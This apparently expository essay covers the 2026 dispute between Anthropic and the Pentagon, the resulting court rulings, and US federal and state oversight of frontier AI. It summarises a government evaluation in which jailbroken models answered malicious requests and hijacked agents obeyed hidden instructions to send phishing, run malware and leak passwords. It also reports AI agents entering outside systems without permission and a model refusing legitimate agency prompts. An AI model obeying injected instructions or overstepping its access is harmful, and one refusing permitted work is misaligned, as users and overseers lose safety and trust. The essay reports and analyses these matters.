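In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a clause that let it, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memorandum extended that demand to every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on the two uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with the Pentagon's Emil Michael from 4 December to 4 March.

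Amodei gave a different reason for each ban. On lethal autonomous warfare, he wrote that Claude was not reliable enough and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He presented the company's proposals as knowledge of how Claude fails, gained from training and testing it, not as advice on how to run a war. The models' inconsistent answers in the crisis simulations support him to some extent, but none of those experiments tested a weapon.

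Amodei objected to mass surveillance mainly because, he argued, AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold travel, phone and purchase records on ten million people. Its staff could not read them all, but a model could combine them into a profile of each person without breaking any rule written with human analysts in mind. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

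In a public statement on 26 February, he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. On this account, the dispute was about who sets the limits. Congress, the courts and an elected president decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove some of them, whereas Anthropic's executives are unelected. If every supplier could forbid lawful missions, a commander would have to follow each supplier's rules, which might change when a contract came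 up for renewal.

The limits were also hard to apply quickly. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. The company may have meant this as a concession, but the offer would be useless to an officer with 90 seconds to intercept a missile. The officer also might not know whether the ban on lethal autonomous warfare covered the interception.

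The Pentagon also argued that it could not count on a model whose maker sets its limits. A buyer cannot inspect a trained model and list everything it will refuse to do. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem, but a unit under fire could not wait for that. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the software will do.

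Both sides were arguing about reliability. Anthropic feared that Claude would kill the wrong people, while the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse an order. Testers can estimate how often a model makes mistakes or refuses, but they cannot test for what terms its maker will ask for next year.

If the Pentagon wanted neither use, the two bans would hardly have restricted it in practice. They would have provided little protection unless a later secretary reversed that position. That secretary could revoke Directive 3000.09, but a contractual ban would have remained, at least until the contract expired.

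### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that many other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.

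Hegseth also mentioned an alternative, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He warned that the Pentagon might use it to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Hegseth's threats to declare Anthropic both a danger and indispensable were an odd combination, and Lin later treated them as evidence that he did not really think the company was a saboteur. Her inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts. Compulsion would still have been a poor answer to distrust. The Pentagon later said that its main fear was of limits hidden during training, and compulsion would have left it using models trained by an unwilling company. Hegseth did not carry out the threat of compulsion, so no court decided whether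 the act can force a developer to drop a usage limit.

On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Trump replied on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

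Michael finished a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also wrote that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before 27 February that his company had no objection to that use.

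Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal notice that same day.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The two designations relied on different statutes. Congress wrote the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that suppliers in a global market could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that a company must challenge a designation under the 2018 act directly in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The company has 60 days to file, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic filed in the D.C. Circuit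 and in California on 9 March.

| Element | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Harm that may result | Spying on a system, or denying, disrupting or otherwise degrading how it works | Includes denying, disrupting or otherwise manipulating how a product works |
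| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same two findings |
| Steps before exclusion | Consult procurement officials, obtain a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, and tell Congress which milder measures were considered | Notify the supplier and let it respond, unless national security is urgently at stake |
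| Reach | National security systems and the technology bought for them | Federal purchasing generally; in this case, Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

The outcome depended largely on the first two rows. An "adversary" who may "subvert" a system sounds like a spy or saboteur, while "any person" who may "manipulate" a product could describe almost any software company, depending on how a court reads "manipulate".

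### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. She ruled on 27 August without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the facts that mattered. Her ruling covered Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under § 3252.

One of those facts contradicted much of Michael's memorandum. Anthropic cannot view, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. To change Claude, it must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before deciding whether to install it. The government offered no evidence against this. By the time of the ruling, it had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and instead argued that the company might hide limits in a future version.

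Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. The statute covers covert acts such as sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to leave. She accepted that an untrustworthy supplier might tamper with an update. But many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could do the same, she pointed out, and Anthropic differed from them only in its questions and public criticism.

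Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He asserted that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of one, not even of ending Anthropic's contracts in the ordinary way. Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time, provided the risk assessment that should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin's broadest finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth had accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling". The record showed no concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the bans for two years and praised the product.

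Lin gave the two years of praise too much weight, because the Pentagon's demands had changed. It could have been satisfied with the old terms in 2024 but not in 2026. The scale of the response is harder to explain as anything but punishment. Addressing hidden limits in military software does not require stopping the housing finance regulator from using Claude, or forbidding a shipbuilder to use it for payroll. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

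Lin also found that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted. At a hearing, the company could have corrected the mistaken belief that it had remote access to Claude.

The government won on a few points. Anthropic failed to show that Trump had no power at all to issue his order, and it lost one of its claims against five agencies that had taken only provisional steps. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and repeated that it could choose any supplier. She did not decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons or whether surveillance law was outdated.

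### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had less success in Washington from the start. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war.

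At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the supply-risk designation "just a spectacular overreach" (Law & Crime, *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*).

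They split the same way on 25 September. Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. The opinion traces the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He saw "no reason to doubt" that the company did so "with noble intentions", but held that its motive did not matter under § 4713. The majority accepted that Lin could reasonably have reached a different result under § 3252, where the word "adversary" implies hostility.

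This reading removed the need to prove that Anthropic could access a deployed model, since training happens before deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also relied on the company's theoretical ability to supply updates and on past refusals, though Anthropic had since resolved them. The record before Lin showed that a new version reaches the Pentagon only after testing and approval. The majority's concern is therefore strongest for limits that testing might miss, such as a refusal that appears only in a rare situation.

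The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It said Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of checking every system that used Claude, which would have been slow, costly and uncertain. It also said he could act first and hear objections later because he had a legitimate need to act quickly. The majority doubted that the designation had done much harm to a company whose reported valuation had since passed $900 billion.

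Henderson thought the majority had ignored the words around "manipulate". Courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. A notice telling guests not to "burn, scratch or otherwise alter" the furniture is about damage, so a guest who moves a cushion has not broken the rule. By the same logic, "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" is about hostile or deceptive acts. Henderson warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

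The majority has a good textual argument, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 even though an existing statute referred to an adversary. But its reading has awkward results. National Law Review points out that a software company could count as a risk because it can cut off customers who do not pay, or because it sends out updates. Under this reading, Lantern's maker would be manipulating the model by training it to refuse to help design a pathogen, although government testers want models to refuse such requests. A secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would do, but the D.C. Circuit was lenient on both points.

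The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, but their accounts of why the government acted are hard to reconcile. Lin found that it was retaliating for speech. The D.C. Circuit found no link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and broke with the company only over the clause. The accounts differ partly because Lin reviewed a government-wide ban announced in angry posts, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower designation that looks more like a purchasing decision. Even so, Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same quarrel. Michael's hopeful email of 4 March also counts against the urgency that the D.C. Circuit accepted, although the country had been at war for four days.

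### What remained in force

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin held that agencies had broken the law by carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin held it unlawful, and the government did not defend it |
| Designation under § 3252 | Lin held it unlawful |
| Designation under § 4713 | In force; the D.C. Circuit upheld it |

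Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban set aside. She said she would issue the injunction in a separate order, and she refused the government's request to delay it by seven days. The government had appealed her temporary order from March, but the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

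On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a statute about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the government replied that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

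By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence unless we know how many similar requests the court refused.

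Anthropic's win in California gave its customers only limited relief, since one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon work. The exclusion applies through a contract clause that forbids the contractor to use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review asks whether that covers an accounting tool built on Claude, or a program the whole company uses, and notes that some firms may drop Claude altogether to be safe.

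Government lawyers had been more permissive about the § 3252 designation. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they said contractors could still use Claude as a tool to write software for military systems. But they were discussing the designation that Lin later ruled unlawful, so a contractor can't safely rely on their statement under § 4713.

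### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal message that the news site The Information later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticizing a direct competitor on the day he lost a customer. Lin's opinion mentions the deal only in passing, without giving its terms.

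A software safety layer could block a forbidden request as it comes in, which Anthropic's contract could not do. Its value would depend on who controls it and what it can recognize. A filter might catch a request to profile a million Americans, but it would struggle to tell whether someone asking Lantern to identify a lorry wanted to count it or destroy it.

The Pentagon had made "all lawful uses" a condition for adding Claude to GenAI.mil. Google, OpenAI and xAI all have models there, so they have probably accepted some version of the clause, though each may have negotiated its own wording or kept its own technical controls. Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with their companies' approach and filed a brief, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic.

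### Private limits as a safeguard

Anthropic's two bans offered weak protection. The company could not detect a breach on a classified network, so it would have learned of one only from a leak or from the Pentagon. A written ban still has some force, because government lawyers read contracts and an officer who wants to refuse an order can cite the ban. But the bans covered only Anthropic's models. If another supplier allows the banned uses, Anthropic's refusal changes which model does the work, and perhaps how well, but does not prevent it.

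Holding to the bans was also expensive. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would have cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth. More than a hundred business customers also contacted it with worries. Few suppliers could afford such a loss, so a smaller company that watched the case would probably accept the clause, even though Anthropic won in one court.

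Companies can also abandon their limits at any time, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. If the government lets suppliers restrict it for good reasons, it may find it hard to stop others from doing so for bad ones. For example, a satellite company might refuse to let the Army use its network in a war that threatened the company's factories abroad.

Still, the two bans should be judged separately. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was partly a safety warning from the people who knew the model best. It resembled the maximum safe speed that an aircraft maker publishes, which is not regarded as a veto over missions. A buyer that ignores such a warning risks its own soldiers' lives. An air force can, however, test the aircraft itself and decide to fly it faster. The equivalent for AI would be to require suppliers to declare, with evidence, what their models cannot do safely, and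 to hold a named official responsible for any decision to exceed those limits.

The surveillance ban is harder to defend as engineering advice, because it would have applied even if Claude did the job perfectly. It depended on Anthropic's view of what the law should forbid. Anthropic may well be right, but a company's contract is a poor substitute for a statute, which would also bind its competitors. The dispute did at least lead the Pentagon to say publicly that it wanted neither use, and members of Congress to propose legal limits.

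### Dependence on one supplier

Civilian agencies dropped Claude with little apparent difficulty. The government's personnel agency blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace it. Hegseth called Anthropic a national security risk but required it to keep supplying Claude in the meantime. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out the contradiction, but it is common when a customer can't quickly replace a supplier. Staff can start writing memos with another company's model in an afternoon, but replacing a model inside a system that helps choose targets takes new software, security approval, testing and training.

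The Pentagon also had difficulty avoiding Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced a scheme to use Mythos, a new model, to help defenders find weaknesses in critical software. Within days NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to use the model, and on 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. When one company has the best model for an urgent task, the government has a strong reason to use it even if it dislikes the company's terms.

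Trump's June memorandum guards against a supplier switching a system off, but Anthropic never had that power over Claude Gov. The Pentagon was vulnerable because it had built the model into systems it could not quickly change, and an "any lawful use" clause would not have fixed that. A supplier that accepts every clause can still go bankrupt, raise its price at renewal or deliver a worse model. The Army would be better protected if it kept a second company's model running alongside Lantern, gave both the same patrol reports and practised switching between them before a war.

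## Testing and regulating AI developers, 2023 to 2026

In June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting its exclusion from Pentagon contracts, the Commerce Department used export controls to keep two of the company's newest models from most customers for nearly three weeks. The government had few other ways to stop a release. No federal statute required developers to submit frontier models for testing, so federal oversight since 2023 has relied mostly on executive orders and voluntary agreements. California and New York have passed binding laws, and the Trump administration has tried to override state AI rules.

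### The reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, the computations in which models learn from data. A company had to report any model it trained, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

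A common rule of thumb puts the operations at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) it learns from. If Lantern had a trillion parameters, it would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, it would take about a month.

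Lantern's maker would have had to describe its training plans and how it protected the model's weights, the file of parameters a thief would need to run a copy. It would also have had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. It would not have needed permission to train or release Lantern.

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. Biden used only the act's power to collect information about industries that matter to defence. Critics thought this stretched a law meant for surveying industrial capacity. At best, the power allowed the government to question companies, and a president who wanted to block a dangerous model would have needed some other authority.

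The threshold was easy to apply because a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training a model. But the threshold did not measure danger, so a company that found a more efficient method, or trained a small model on a large one's answers, could produce a dangerous system without reaching the threshold.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in the order he revoked. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed the new order but complained in Newsday that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something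 it hastily dismantled".

### CAISI and its access to models

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, presenting this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, its core work stayed much the same. It still tested whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, but it also became responsible for comparing American models with foreign ones. In autumn 2026 it changed its name again, to CAISSI.

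CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs by 2024, and both renegotiated them to fit Trump's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. The agreements allow testing before and after release and in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

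Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed. If the public version of Lantern refuses to explain how to break into a power grid, a tester learns something about its safeguards but little about its capabilities. Testing the stripped version shows how much an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights. A full assessment needs both versions, because the safeguards needed to make a model acceptable depend on its capabilities, and a weak model may need none.

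CAISI cannot block a release. The developers agreed to share their models but not to be bound by the centre's findings, and Congress has not given it permanent legal standing or any power to license. If CAISI found that Lantern could plan an attack on a power grid, it could warn the company and alert other agencies, but the company could still release the model.

CAISI has no formal power, so publishing its findings is an important source of influence, because a bad report can put off customers. It lost most of that influence in 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that Commerce's announcement of the May agreements was gone from its website about a week after it was made. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop issuing assessments while they put Trump's new order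 into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reported that testing continued internally. The halt was meant to be temporary, but in November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing.

The centre is also short of people and money. Its $10 million a year would pay for 40 specialists at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked and whose shares he had given up to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's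 staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear it will let the White House soften the centre's findings.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's best-known published evaluation shows what the center can do and how a political brief can affect the way officials present its work. In 2025, CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because the company publishes its models' weights. The testers used 19 benchmarks, a mix of public tests and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

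According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best across 13 benchmarks at 35 percent lower cost.

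The security results matter more to anyone considering such a model. In a jailbreak, a user phrases a forbidden request so that the model answers it anyway. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

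A ratio of 12 can describe very different risks. If the American agents obeyed one malicious instruction in 1,000, DeepSeek's obeyed 12, which some buyers might accept for harmless work. If the American agents obeyed 5 percent, DeepSeek's obeyed 60 percent. If anything, the comparison favored DeepSeek, since CAISI used the company's most secure model for these tests.

Lutnick concluded more broadly that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The scores support the first claim for the models CAISI tested, but they are weaker evidence for the second, because an American model that follows 8 percent of malicious requests after a simple jailbreak is not safe either. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and an administration that wants to sell American AI has a strong reason to publish results like these. Publishing an equally damaging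 report on a model the Pentagon was about to buy would have been a harder test of the centre's independence.

### The review order and the export ban

In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft of an executive order on model reviews because he did not want the government to slow innovation. According to TechTarget, that draft gave the government 90 days with a model. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days.

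Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), security agencies write classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then let the government examine the model before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as power grid operators. The government helps choose those partners.

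The order demotes CAISI without mentioning it. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work, while Commerce is only consulted, through NIST. The order also covers fewer risks than CAISI does. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not become a covered model, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

The administration finished the details by early August and kept them confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or disclose who took part. OpenAI volunteered that it had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Secrecy is reasonable for the test questions, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train on the answers. Secrecy is harder to justify for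 the rules on who must do what. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the knowledge to catch a mistake.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is more forgiving. It compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents and research to make safe, and argues that no good safety test exists yet for officials to hide. That is probably true of safety as a whole, but CAISI's DeepSeek report had shown that testers can measure some parts of it and publish the results without revealing the test questions.

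Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce showed that it could stop a model. It used export controls, which normally govern what leaves the country, to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models worldwide. Officials said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that CNN had identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic disputed the severity of the flaw and called Commerce's order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026).

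Commerce allowed some trusted American organizations access to Mythos after two weeks and lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. That wording suggests licensing, which Trump had expressly declined to authorize in his order. Neither Commerce nor Anthropic explained what had changed in the model, so other developers could not learn how to avoid the same treatment. OpenAI also held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the testing but not "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

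### The White House accord

During 2026, AI agents from several developers got into outside computer systems without permission. On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework, which none of its models had reached before. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, but on 29 September he signed a one-page accord on safety with six companies. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* linked the accord's timing to growing concern about rogue agents.

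The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, did not sign. The companies promised to monitor their models, during both training and use, for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to prevent the models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team at each company must check that these controls work and fix them if they don't, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). An outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board are also supposed to check the company.

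The accord is voluntary, and for two months it had few public deadlines. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on the following dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
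| Announce how it will put controls on its models in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have the independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors may therefore start work a month before any minimum standards exist. The standards are also internal, so Lantern's maker could pass by meeting weak ones. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow public accounting rules and can face legal penalties for a false report.

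The accord provides neither.

The Associated Press notes that developers can also limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them, and that the administration has not explained how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises. Federal law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers, so the Federal Trade Commission might be able to penalize a developer that falsely advertised its compliance.

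Even a willing auditor would find AI agents hard to test. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, such as using a password without authorization. An auditor therefore has to examine every step, which takes far more work when an agent runs for days.

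### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel agency; and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other dual-use applications; and the control of models and accountability for them. Clayton said the Force had also agreed on how to make sure the companies carry out the accord. The Force's members then took part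 in the December meeting that set the dates.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role in regulating it. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the companies' last deadline. That is probably too early to judge whether the audits work. By early December, the Force had organized the companies' promises but had not announced any binding rules for developers.

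### State laws and the attempt to override them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

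Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outsiders were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

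The act does not require developers to let the state test their models, and its definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If an agent broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, that might not count as an incident unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

The act largely leaves out defence, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". If the Army used Lantern to plan a lawful strike, Lantern's maker would not have to cover that danger in its published plan. California could hardly regulate military operations anyway, but the exclusion means that the "any lawful use" clause permits the same uses that the state's disclosure rules leave out. The maker would still have to assess Lantern's other catastrophic risks before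 release, and the Army could read the results.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 applies to employers that use AI rather than to its developers. It bars employers from using AI that discriminates in hiring or promotion and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions.

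Developers and the administration object to state AI laws because a company might have to satisfy fifty sets of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a long moratorium on such laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome rules. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the president needs Congress or a judge to do it.

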